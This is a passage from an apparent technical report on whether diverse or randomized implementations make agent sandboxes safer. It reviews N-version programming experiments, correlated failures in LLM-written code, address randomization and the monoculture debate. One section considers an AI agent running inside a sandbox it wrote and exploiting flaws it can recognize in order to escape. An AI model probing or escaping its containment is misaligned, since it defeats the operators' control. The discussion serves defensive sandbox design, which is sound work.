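John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, wanted to test the conjecture. They point out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that it included no number an experiment could contradict. Avizienis had written only that shared errors were "not likely". Knight and Leveson therefore tested the stricter claim that failures are statistically independent, which some engineers already assumed when calculating the reliability of real systems.

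### The missile-launch experiment

The students had to write a program for an imaginary missile defence system. Its input is a set of parameters and a list of up to 100 radar points, each with two coordinates. The program checks 15 conditions on the points, combines the results according to rules in the input, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It reports 241 yes-or-no values, the last of which is the launch decision.

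Nine students in Virginia and 18 in California each wrote a version in Pascal, 554 lines long on average. Knight and Leveson left all algorithms out of the specification so that the students could choose their own. The students tested their programs and then submitted them to an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Each program got a different set of inputs, because a common set would have filtered out the faults that several programs shared.

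The researchers then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs, which followed a pattern that Boeing engineers considered realistic. Six versions never failed, the average version failed on about 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%.

Knight and Leveson reported in 1986 that at least two versions failed on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two versions failed on 551 of these inputs, three on 343, four on 242, and between five and eight on the other 119. If the versions had failed independently, about 127 inputs would be expected to cause more than one failure. This estimate comes from multiplying the known failure rates for every pair of versions and adding up the products. The actual count was ten times the estimate and about 100 standard deviations above it. A count 2.33 standard deviations above the estimate would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

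Knight and Leveson said that their conclusion about this one program might not extend to others. But they advised against using N-version programming in critical systems if the safety case assumed independent failures.

Diversity still made the system much more reliable. A majority vote among three randomly chosen versions failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for a single version, so it was about 19 times better. If the versions had failed independently, it would have been more than 600 times better. Stacked sandboxes correspond to a system that fails only if both of two versions fail. Based on the same counts, two randomly chosen versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. That is 54 times better than a single version, compared with about 1,900 times better if failures had been independent.

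### Why the programs failed together

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traces the failures to the code. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others. Bishop counts eight groups of similar faults in the 27 programs, the largest affecting four programs.

Other joint failures came from errors that had nothing obvious in common, sometimes in different parts of the programs. Brilliant and colleagues attributed this to special cases in the input that cause trouble at several points in the solution. Two programmers can make mistakes in different places, and the same unusual arrangement of radar points exposes both. Comparing two programs' faults can therefore make the programs look more independent than they are. The researchers also doubted that small changes in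 how the programmers worked would have removed much of the overlap. Both of their findings fit the uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee had modelled.

Bishop describes another mechanism, error masking, which can produce joint failures even if the underlying errors are independent. Suppose two programs allow an action if any one of several conditions holds, and both miscalculate one of them. The error shows only when all the other conditions are false, because otherwise the answer is "yes" either way. If that happens on 1% of inputs, both programs' errors can show only on that 1%, and the programs fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts. The launch problem has many "or" rules like this, so Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case.

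This is a good reason not to treat the factor of ten as typical of all software. It doesn't justify assuming independence, though, because most programs have some logic that hides errors in this way. So does a sandbox with several overlapping checks, where a mistake in one check goes unnoticed until a request arrives that none of the others would block.

### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answered their objections one by one in an unusually angry 1990 paper.

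The critics pointed to an experiment at UCLA, run with the aerospace company Honeywell, in which six teams each used a different programming language. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical. Avizienis and Lyu saw this as a major disagreement with the 1986 result. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults, while independence concerns failures on the same input, which the UCLA researchers had not reported. Knight and Leveson were right. In their own experiment, quite different faults had made programs fail on the same input.

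The critics objected that the programmers were students who had written the versions for a class. The critics' own programmers were also students, though UCLA paid them and they worked in the summer. Knight and Leveson mention one participant with more than ten years of professional experience whose faults coincided with those of a student who had none. A project with teams in England, Norway and Finland is better evidence than this single case. Its experienced programmers wrote software for shutting down a nuclear reactor, and according to Bishop they left no design faults. Every remaining fault came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification, and two were common to two versions. Professionals may well make fewer mistakes, but several of them can still make the same mistake when the specification is bad.

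The complaint about testing has more merit. Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure was inadequate for such software, but said its only purpose was to keep unusable programs out of the experiment. They added that their versions failed less often than those in UCLA's earlier studies. They also cited work by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson on eight versions of another program, in which extensive testing tended to miss the faults that caused joint failures, since testers overlook the same special cases as programmers. Later experiments suggest that the critics were partly right, because heavier testing left far fewer faulty versions and so fewer that could fail together. This finding concerns the size of the problem, while the 1986 paper claimed only that the problem exists.

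Avizienis also thought the problem was too small to allow real diversity, since its specification had six pages and UCLA's had 64. This objection fails because UCLA's specification was long from prescribing algorithms and intermediate results, and the UCLA researchers themselves had written that it left programmers too little freedom. Both programs were also tiny by industrial standards.

The critics wanted a documented protocol to keep the programmers from influencing each other. Knight and Leveson had one, and some of the students were also 3,000 miles apart and didn't know each other. All the correlated failures involved versions from both universities, so copying can't explain them.

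Joseph also disagreed with Knight and Leveson about what counts as a failure. Joseph argued that if most versions fail but give different wrong answers, the vote produces no result, which isn't the same as a wrong result. Knight and Leveson answered that, by that standard, any program could be made perfectly reliable by having it stop every time. Their answer is decisive for an aircraft, but a sandbox can usually refuse a request safely. If two checkers disagree about a request and the system denies it, the agent loses some work but doesn't escape.

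Avizienis objected to the word "experiment" because it implied that others could repeat the procedure. Knight and Leveson had published their specification so that others could repeat their work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes how researchers used that specification in 2026 for programs written by AI models.

### Four universities and an aircraft sensor

NASA paid for a larger study, with a harder problem and more testing. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), twenty teams at four American universities wrote programs for a navigation instrument with eight accelerometers on the four sides of a pyramid-like block. Each program had to calculate the vehicle's acceleration and to recognize and ignore failed accelerometers. The specification had problems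 at the start. *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance*, a report on how the teams produced the versions, includes more than 200 questions from the programmers in its appendices.

The versions went through a certification test of 1,196 inputs and then an operational test of 920,746. Up to eight of the twenty still failed on the same input. According to Bishop, many of the faults were nearly identical and came from misreading the specification or misunderstanding the problem. Two quite different faults also caused versions to fail together very often. Both were in the part of the program that decides which sensors have stopped working, and both tended to show when a sensor's status changed.

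Published estimates of the benefit of diversity in this study differ widely. Knight and Leveson give a failure rate of 0.006 for a single version and 0.0002 for a majority of three, a factor of 30. Bishop gives an average improvement of a factor of 4. Knight and Leveson took their numbers from a report that had not yet been published, which may explain part of the difference. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, claim an improvement of 80 to 330 times and list a single-version failure rate of 0.069. That rate is hard to reconcile with their remark that the faulty versions produced almost 100,000 failures, which implies a failure rate of less than 1% per version.

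The trios behind Bishop's average also varied widely. Between 60% and 80% of the possible trios masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, while a tenth of them reduced the failure rate by 20% or less. An operator using a single trio could have had a nearly perfect system or one hardly better than a single program, and would have had trouble finding out which.

Cai and colleagues repeated the study in Hong Kong in 2002 with a corrected specification. Thirty-four teams of undergraduates wrote the program in C, and each version had to pass about 1,200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran it on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty versions handled every random input correctly.

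During development, though, the students in Hong Kong repeated some of the mistakes that American students had made in Pascal 17 years earlier. Eleven teams in the NASA study forgot to cut the sensor readings down to 12 bits, and so did four in Hong Kong. In both studies, the display had the most shared faults, although it was one of the easiest parts. Thirteen of the 34 teams set its mode wrongly. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers paid it little attention because it seemed simple. Uneven difficulty therefore can't fully explain the shared faults, unless "difficult" also covers parts that programmers neglect to check.

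The four faulty versions failed together on 57 inputs. If their failures were independent, about 63 would be expected, so the Hong Kong programs look independent on this measure. But one pair failed together three times as often as expected, and another pair never failed together, although about 17 joint failures were expected. With only four faulty programs, the close match between the totals could easily be luck.

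Cai and colleagues estimate that a three-version vote improves reliability 900 to 20,000 times, which is too high. Their calculation assumes that three versions are 11 times as reliable as two, a figure they get by dividing the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible trios. But each failing pair belongs to 32 trios and outvotes the third version in all of them. With that correction, a trio fails about 0.3 times in 100,000 inputs, compared with 139 times for a single version, an improvement of about 460 times. If the system fails only when both of two versions fail, the improvement is about 1,370 times.

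### Thousands of programs from a contest

These experiments each used a few dozen programs at most. Meine van der Meulen found a much larger supply in the Online Judge, a website run from the University of Valladolid in Spain, where anyone can submit solutions to programming problems and have them checked automatically. By May 2004 it had collected about 2.5 million programs, mostly from people of university age, for some 1,500 problems.

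In one problem, programmers had to find the longest sequence produced by any starting number in a given range. Each sequence starts from a whole number, which the program halves if it is even and otherwise triples and adds one, repeating this until it reaches 1. One trap is that the range may be given with its larger end first. Of 13,575 programmers, 5,506 solved the problem at the first attempt and roughly 8,000 did not. In his doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) found no more than 258 different sets of failing inputs among all the first attempts, so many of the incorrect programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

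To measure the benefit of diversity, he kept only each programmer's first program, ran it on thousands of inputs, and calculated how often two randomly chosen programs would both fail. He then removed the worst programs step by step, repeating the calculation each time, which showed how the benefit changes as the programs get better.

Among unreliable programs, failures were close to independent, but the benefit was limited because two independent programs that each fail half the time still fail together a quarter of the time. Among reliable programs, adding a second version reduced failures by a factor of about 100 on average. This is a large gain, but much less than independence would give. If two programs each failed on one input in 10,000 and their failures were independent, the pair would fail 10,000 times less often than one program alone. Researchers at City University in London and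 the University of Bristol found a similar range of improvement by planting faults in a program to create many faulty versions. Pairs of these versions were generally 10 to 100 times as reliable as one.

Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, examined 36,123 programs written for one specification and then 89,402 programs written for 60. Most of the findings from the first specification also held across the 60. Pairing programs written in different languages made diversity slightly more effective, but less than one might hope.

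Van der Meulen also studied a safeguard that takes less work to write than a second full program, a simple check for obviously wrong output. Such checks helped, but much less than a second program did. Whether a check caught anything depended largely on luck, because it had to match the mistakes programmers actually made.

The programmers worked unsupervised and may have shared ideas, and their programs are much smaller than any sandbox. But this is the only study here with enough programming problems to show that the result doesn't depend on one unlucky specification.

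| Study | Versions | Average single failure rate | Majority of three | System fails only if both of two fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.0007 | about 19 times better | about 54 times better |
| Eckhardt and colleagues | 20 | about 0.006 | 4 to 30 times better | – |
| Cai and colleagues | 34 | 0.0014 | about 460 times better | about 1,370 times better |
| Van der Meulen | thousands per problem | varied on purpose | – | about 100 times better for reliable programs |

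The spread of results in the table explains why Littlewood and colleagues saw clear evidence of some benefit but no agreement about its size. The spread probably reflects the quality of the specification and the testing at least as much as the diversity of the programs. The Hong Kong teams had a corrected specification and strict acceptance tests, and most of their versions had no detectable faults, so few versions could share any.

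### What carries over to sandboxes

Sandbox builders have at least as much in common as these programmers did. Two teams that each write a program like gVisor have to imitate the same Linux system calls from the same documentation, and they learned from similar textbooks. Students in two countries, 17 years apart, forgot the same step, so two such teams will probably make some of the same mistakes. Many sandboxes also share code, which the launch programmers did not.

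Written requirements need particular care because testing removes other mistakes more easily. Bishop describes a German experiment with reactor software in which 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification. A test written from a faulty requirement can't reveal the fault, and the same would be true of tests written from a faulty standard for agent sandboxes.

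The programs in these experiments were also more alike than some sandboxes are. Every team solved the same problem in software, and no experiment compared programs that differ as much as gVisor and a microVM do.

The weak effect of different programming languages applies to errors of logic, because Van der Meulen left out programs that crashed or made illegal memory accesses on the Online Judge. The choice of language matters most for memory errors, which attackers often exploit, so his result shouldn't discourage anyone from writing a sandbox in a safer language.

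The column for a majority of three has no bearing on fleet diversity, because a fleet of sandboxes doesn't vote. If an operator spread its agents evenly over the 27 versions from the launch experiment and sent every input to all of them, about 1.6% of inputs would defeat at least one version, 23 times the rate for an average version used alone. But more than nine in ten of those inputs would defeat only one version, and the worst would defeat eight, or 30% of the fleet. As in the earlier probability calculation, the average loss would be the same as with a single average version.

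Six of the 27 versions never failed, so an operator who could identify them in advance could have standardized on one and done better than with either option. But finding them took a million tests, and those tests did not cover inputs outside the pattern that Boeing's engineers suggested.

For layered diversity, the last column of the table is closer to the right comparison. Canada's CANDU nuclear reactors have a similar arrangement, in which two different computer systems can each trigger a separate shutdown mechanism without a vote. However, the factors of 54 and 100 in that column hold for accidents, not for attackers who choose their inputs.

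Failing inputs cluster together, which widens the difference between random inputs and those an attacker chooses. Knight and his colleague Paul Ammann mapped the inputs that made the launch programs fail by varying two radar coordinates and holding the rest fixed (Knight 1987, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*). The failing inputs formed patches in which the program was always wrong. One patch was tens of billions of times as large as another. Random tests will almost never land in the smaller patch, so it adds next to nothing to the failure rate. But an attacker who finds it by reading the code can trigger the failure as often as he likes.

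Against an attacker, whether a version has any fault at all may be a more informative measure. In the launch experiment, testing found at least one fault in 21 of 27 versions, so two versions chosen at random would both be faulty about 60% of the time. Bishop also describes a later flight-control experiment by Lyu and Yutao He, which had two rounds of acceptance testing. After the first round, 7 of 12 versions had no known faults. After the second, 11 of 12 had none, so a single version chosen at random would be faulty about 8% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the problems and teams differed and many faults would be of no use to an attacker. But it suggests that adding a second barrier of ordinary quality can be worth less than testing the first thoroughly. Knight and Leveson complained in 1990 that almost nobody had compared N-version programming with spending the same money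 on a single version.

Variety can also help with that testing. Developers can run two programs on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement. When researchers did this with the reactor programs from England, Norway and Finland, they found 31 of 33 distinct faults. On the launch programs, the method found as many faults as more laborious methods did. A sandbox developer could likewise send the same requests to gVisor and to Linux itself and investigate every difference. An operator that runs all its agents in one design could still benefit, because the method only requires a second implementation to exist somewhere. The comparison would miss any mistake that both implementations share.

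## Experiments with AI-written versions and randomized copies

Voting, stacking and comparing all need more than one implementation, and for decades the cost deterred most people. Shape of Code estimates that N independent versions cost about N times as much as one. It is much cheaper to have language models write many programs from one specification, or to have a compiler or operating system automatically randomize the copies of a single program.

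AI-written programs now cost very little. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports spending $419.40 to generate and analyse 900 web applications, or about 47 cents each. Coding agents can also write larger programs, such as the 34 chess engines that two agents built across 17 languages, described in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026). But extra versions are only worth having if they fail in different ways, and somebody still has to review, update and repair each one. For a sandbox, that work probably costs more than the writing.

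### The missile-launch program, written by agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's missile-launch specification to five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents used 23 models between them, and each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 inputs. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on one million random inputs.

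At least two versions failed on 429 of the inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. One very bad version accounts for most of the 115, because it failed on 10,469 inputs and so would often have coincided with others by chance. Without it, the expected count would be about 31 and the actual count would still be 429, which is 14 times as high, compared with the students' factor of ten.

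The published counts imply that 18 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages. Among pairs of faulty versions in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. The share was 65% for pairs from the same agent and 55% for pairs from different agents, so changing the agent helped only a little.

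The table compares these programs with the students'. The agents' figures in its last two rows follow from the published counts.

| Measure | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions that never failed | 6 of 27 | 27 of 48 |
| Failures per million inputs, average version | 702 | 387 |
| Failures per million, majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| Failures per million, both of two versions | 13 | 57 |
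| Most versions that one input defeated | 30% | 37.5% |

The agents wrote better programs than the students, but combinations of the agents' programs did worse than combinations of the students'. Counting a failure only when two versions failed together cut failures by a factor of about 7 for the agents and 54 for the students. If the agents' versions had failed independently, the factor would have been about 3,800.

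Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting removed two thirds of the failures, and 68% of all possible trios never failed. But none of the 11 Codex versions that passed the acceptance test failed either, so an operator who had chosen only Codex would have done better than one who mixed agents. The experiment covered one specification, with one program per combination of agent, model and language, and stronger models have since replaced the ones it used.

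### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used many more problems. They gave 224 programming contest tasks to twelve models in five languages, using three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. They generated five programs per task for each combination and discarded the 41% that failed basic tests.

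Among the remaining programs, about two thirds of the pairs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than chance would explain. The overlap was even stronger on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. This is bad for security because attackers look for flaws in these rarely used cases.

To compare the ways of adding variety, the researchers calculated how much a vote among three programs improved reliability, as a share of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Three programs from one model achieved 27% of that improvement, and programs from different models achieved 44%. Mixing languages raised the share from 37% to 44%, while mixing prompts raised it only from 41% to 44%. An operator who wants varied programs should therefore change the model first and expect little from asking the same model to be creative.

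Even the most reliable pair of models, at 97%, did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, at 98%. The researchers also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one task, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, which would have made them look diverse from test results alone, but most had the same underlying mistake.

Nogueira and colleagues consider contest problems a best case for independence because their specifications are unusually precise. This seems right for faults caused by misunderstanding the specification. It is less clear for faults deep inside a large program, where two designs may have little in common. Contest programs are too small to contain many such faults. The study also left out the largest models of its time.

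### Correlated errors outside programming

Language models also make the same mistakes outside coding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies.

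Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse trend in programs, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. They measured whether programs fail on the same inputs, whereas Kim and colleagues measured whether wrong answers match. Failure on the same inputs is closer to the problem with sandboxes, since two barriers that wrongly allow the same request have failed together, even if the causes differ. It is still unclear whether better models will write more varied code.

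Lower correlation may also buy less than it seems to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering each model's error rate to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. In the experiment, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing different families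 raised joint errors slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that, with more than two models, correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose 5% of problems defeat every model, and on the rest each model fails independently 20% of the time. Two models then fail together on 8.8% of problems and five models on 5.03%, but adding more models can't bring the rate below 5%. In Chen's tests on code, all 18 models failed on 5 of 63 hard problems.

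Chen also gave models the same 79 science questions in two forms. When the questions were multiple choice, at least one model got each question right, but when the models had to write their own answers, they all failed the same ten questions. Writing a sandbox is much more like writing an answer than choosing one, so multiple-choice results may understate the danger that every version has the same hole.

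Panels of AI reviewers have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, k judges with average error correlation φ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges, so these nine were equivalent to about 2.2. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. Reviewing sandbox code is a very different task, but an operator would be unwise to treat approval by nine models as nine independent approvals.

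### Would AI-written sandboxes share flaws?

None of these experiments involved a sandbox. The nearest evidence comes from security flaws in other AI-written software. Kordonsky and colleagues studied web applications written by six models. For each model, they listed which flaws tended to occur with which visible features, then used the lists to predict flaws in new applications. When they used the wrong model's list, the share of flaws they predicted fell by about a quarter. This suggests that many flaws are common to several models, but that each model also has its own patterns. Automatic scanners identified the flaws and were right in roughly 80% of the cases the researchers checked.

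*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026), a much smaller study, found that 9 of 17 kinds of flaw appeared in code from all three models tested. The study covered only nine scripts, and an AI reviewer produced the list of flaws, so the numbers are weak evidence.

Several AI-written sandboxes would therefore probably share some flaws, especially in handling ambiguous requirements or rare cases. A second AI-written barrier may still be worth having, since it takes little effort to write. But Ron and colleagues' data suggest planning for perhaps a tenfold reduction in random failures, far short of a thousandfold. The reduction could be smaller against an attacker, because a single well-chosen input would have defeated more than a third of the versions in their experiment.

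### Would an attacking model share the author's blind spots?

A model that writes a sandbox and later runs inside it as an agent may recognize its own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) had models review 89 programs that they had written themselves, each with a flaw that a mathematical tool had proved. The models recognized 70 of them as vulnerable. Because all the programs were flawed, the test doesn't show how often the models would have raised false alarms, but an attacker can tolerate many false alarms.

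*SPLASH* (2026) offers the explanation that a model may know enough to recognize a flaw but fail to use that knowledge while writing code, and that a separate request to audit the finished program prompts the model to use it. Like the auditor, an attacking agent examines a finished program. It can also test its ideas by running them, and it needs to find only one flaw.

The 19 programs that the models wrongly passed suggest some blind spots persist. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) makes a related point about prevention, that security hints a model writes for itself can't reveal flaws it doesn't know about. Blind spots limit the defender more than the attacker, because the defender has to find every serious flaw, while the attacker may later use a different or newer model with other blind spots. A developer should therefore first ask the model that wrote the code to audit it, which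 is cheap and finds many flaws, and then ask other models and people.

Automatic tests need the same care. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that tests a model generated after faulty code caught significantly fewer faults than tests it generated independently. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that AI-written tests often miss the kinds of mistakes people make, so people need to help design the tests for human-written sandboxes such as gVisor.

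### Randomizing the copies of one program

Randomization can produce different copies of a program without anyone writing a second version. In 1993 the computer scientist Fred Cohen proposed automatically rewriting an operating system's programs into different forms that do the same work, so that an attack built for one copy would fail on another. In 1997 Stephanie Forrest, Anil Somayaji and David Ackley argued more generally for removing unnecessary similarity between computers. Their prototype compiler added random amounts of padding to the memory a program uses.

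These methods work against memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. An attacker can often use such an error to make the program run instructions the attacker chooses, but usually has to know where those instructions are in memory. If every copy has the same layout, an attacker can work out the address on one machine and use it on all the others.

Address-space layout randomization places a program's code, libraries and data at random positions each time the program starts. Linux users could add it from 2001. *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (Naraine, 2006) reports that Microsoft announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would get "code-scrambling diversity", three years after the security expert Dan Geer criticized the Windows monoculture. Microsoft kept one code base but made the running copies differ.

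The protection depends on the number of possible positions. With n random bits there are 2ⁿ positions, and a single guess is right with probability 1/2ⁿ. Vista used 8 bits for programs and libraries, early Linux versions on 32-bit processors used 16 for libraries, and 64-bit Linux normally uses 28.

| Random bits | Possible positions | Average guesses against one unchanging copy | Copies breached by one guess at each of a million |
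| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 256 | about 128 | about 3,900 |
| 16 | 65,536 | about 33,000 | about 15 |
| 28 | 268 million | about 134 million | 0.004 |

Hovav Shacham and colleagues showed in 2004 that 16 bits of randomness were too few to protect a web server. An attacker could guess the memory layout in under four minutes on average, because the server replaced each crashed process with another that had the same layout. At the same speed, guessing 28 bits would take about ten days and cause more than a hundred million crashes, which the server's operators should notice.

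The last column matters most to a large operator. An attacker who makes one guess at each of a million sandboxes will get into thousands of them if there are 8 bits to guess, but probably none if there are 28.

All these numbers apply only if the attacker has to guess. If a second flaw reveals an address, the attacker can calculate the rest of that region's layout, and the number of bits no longer matters. Copying can also undo the randomization, because microVMs that start from one saved memory image have the same layout inside, including the guest kernel, unless something randomizes it again. Linux randomizes its own kernel much less than ordinary programs, with only about 500 positions for the kernel's code on a typical 64-bit PC. However, a wrong guess usually crashes the machine, so the attacker gets very few attempts.

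### Finer changes, and copies that check each other

Compilers can also change the order of functions, the choice of instructions and the spacing between them, so that one leaked address reveals much less about the rest of the program. Andrei Homescu and colleagues reported in 2013 that inserting random do-nothing instructions slowed programs by only about 1% if the compiler left out the most frequently used code. Simple address randomization barely slows programs on 64-bit processors. On 32-bit processors, however, Mathias Payer measured an average slowdown of about 10% in 2012 for programs built to run at any address.

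Distribution is harder. If every customer has a different program file, crash reports are difficult to compare, and an auditor can't check one file on behalf of everyone. The developer can solve the auditing problem by recording the random seed for each copy, so that an auditor can rebuild the exact file, but must then keep the seeds secret from attackers.

N-variant systems do not need secrets. Benjamin Cox, David Evans and colleagues, including John Knight of the missile-launch experiment, presented the idea in 2006. A monitor runs two differently arranged copies of a program side by side on the same input. In one design, every valid address starts with a 0 in the first copy and a 1 in the second. If an attack supplies a complete address, that address is valid in at most one copy. The other copy crashes, and the monitor stops both and raises an alarm.

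An N-variant system makes its copies' failures negatively correlated by construction, but only for one kind of attack. An attack that relies on distances within memory, which are the same in both copies, can still succeed. Running two copies also adds much more overhead than randomization alone. The researchers measured about 18% more delay on a two-copy web server under light load, and about half the throughput under heavy load. The copies can also diverge for harmless reasons, such as reading the clock at slightly different moments, so the monitor has to return the same results to both.

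### What randomization leaves untouched

All these transformations preserve what the program does, including anything it does wrong. If OpenShell's supervisor misapplied a network rule, every randomized copy would misapply it in the same way, so comparing two copies running side by side would not reveal the error. The same is true of a container with the wrong folder mounted or a proxy that lets data leave through an approved destination.

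How much an operator gains from randomization therefore depends on the sandbox. Linux is mostly written in C, a language in which memory errors are common, so randomization is valuable for process sandboxes and containers, which rely directly on the host's kernel. gVisor is written in Go and Firecracker in Rust, and both languages prevent most memory errors. Randomizing these two programs therefore adds less protection, although both still depend on the host's kernel.

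Fine-grained variety may also protect less against AI attackers than against human ones. Some of its protection came from making attackers adapt their attack to each copy, and a capable model could do much of that work easily. A large number of secret random bits doesn't have this weakness, because a model can't guess them any better than a person can.

Within these limits, randomization reduces the tradeoff between pooled effort and variety. Reviewers can audit one shared code base and developers can repair it once, while the running copies still differ in ways that matter for memory errors. In the earlier example, the single design had a 4% annual chance of a flaw that exposed every agent. Suppose half of those flaws are memory errors, and randomization confines each of them to a negligible part of the fleet. The chance of losing every agent then falls to 2%, and the expected squared share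 falls from 0.04 to 0.02.

An operator with four designs can randomize them too. Under the same assumptions, the squared share for the mixed fleet falls from 0.0325 to about 0.014, so the mixed fleet still does better on that measure. The single design still has the lower average loss, 2% compared with 5%.

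## The software monoculture debate

Microsoft began to randomize Windows during a public argument about whether so many people should be running it. The argument started in September 2003, when seven security specialists, including Dan Geer and Bruce Schneier, published a report on the dangers of a software monoculture through a trade group that had long criticized Microsoft. The report was about office and home computers, but most of the arguments for and against a standard sandbox came up in the dispute. Two large failures since then, in 2014 and 2024, provide evidence about some of the claims.

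### The case against Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warns mainly about cascades, in which every computer that an attack takes over goes on to attack others. A cascade needs computers with the same flaw and a network that connects them. It spreads fastest when nearly all the computers are alike, because the attacking program doesn't need to determine what system each one runs. Backup computers don't help if they have the flaw too. The paper recommends running several kinds of system, as farmers plant more than one crop.

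By one estimate, Windows had over 97% of the market. Users found it hard to leave because they needed Microsoft Office to exchange documents with everyone else, and Microsoft had tied Office closely to Windows.

The group also blamed this dominance for bad software, arguing that close ties between Microsoft's programs kept competitors out but made the whole too complex for anyone to understand. Geer and colleagues put the amount of code in Microsoft's operating systems at four to six times that of competing systems. They assumed that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, and inferred that Windows would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This inference is the weakest step in the report, because it isn't based on a count of actual flaws. The complaint about quality is also separate from the one about monoculture, which depends on how widely a system is used, not on how many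 flaws it has.

The group argued that patching didn't solve the problem. Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches by mid-September, about one every six days, but ordinary users ignored them and operators of critical systems feared that a patch would break something.

The group therefore wanted governments to limit any operating system to 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry, and to require Microsoft to publish its interfaces and offer Office on other systems. In agent sandbox terms, this is a standard interface with multiple implementations. *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reports that Geer lost his job at the security firm @stake, which did business with Microsoft, the day after the group's paper was published, though both companies denied that Microsoft was involved.

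### What the worms showed

The group's main evidence was a series of worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. They wrote that Nimda and Slammer had attacked millions of Windows machines. Nimda could get in through any of five flaws, while Slammer relied on one for which a patch had existed for six months. They also cited a consulting firm's estimate that another worm, SoBig, had caused nearly $30 billion in damage.

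Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, debated Geer in 2004 and cited the Slammer worm against him. Slammer had infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the Internet, he said, yet its traffic measurably slowed the whole network. Charney argued that if so few machines could do so much harm, the world would need millions of operating systems, not two.

A simple model suggests that he was partly right. Suppose each infected computer contacts ten others at random before somebody disinfects it. If all computers share the flaw, each infects ten more. With two equally common systems, each still infects five, and the worm reaches nearly every vulnerable machine, although only half of all machines are vulnerable. The outbreak dies out only when each infected computer infects fewer than one other, which takes more than ten equally common systems, far fewer than millions but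 far more than anyone proposed.

Disinfecting computers more than ten times as fast would stop the worm just as well. So would using five systems and disinfecting computers more than twice as fast. In this model, variety and quick repair are substitutes, so the case for variety is weaker for machines that their owner can repair quickly.

### The replies

Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft doubted that monocultures exist. In *Monocultures are hard to find in practice* (2003), he questioned what "essentially the same software" can mean when one product has many versions and configurations, and he also questioned the term "cascading failures". Marcus Ranum, a firewall designer, made a similar point in 2003. In *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria?* (2003), O'Grady gave the example of Windows machines with current patches and a firewall, which had escaped Blaster, a worm that spread that summer.

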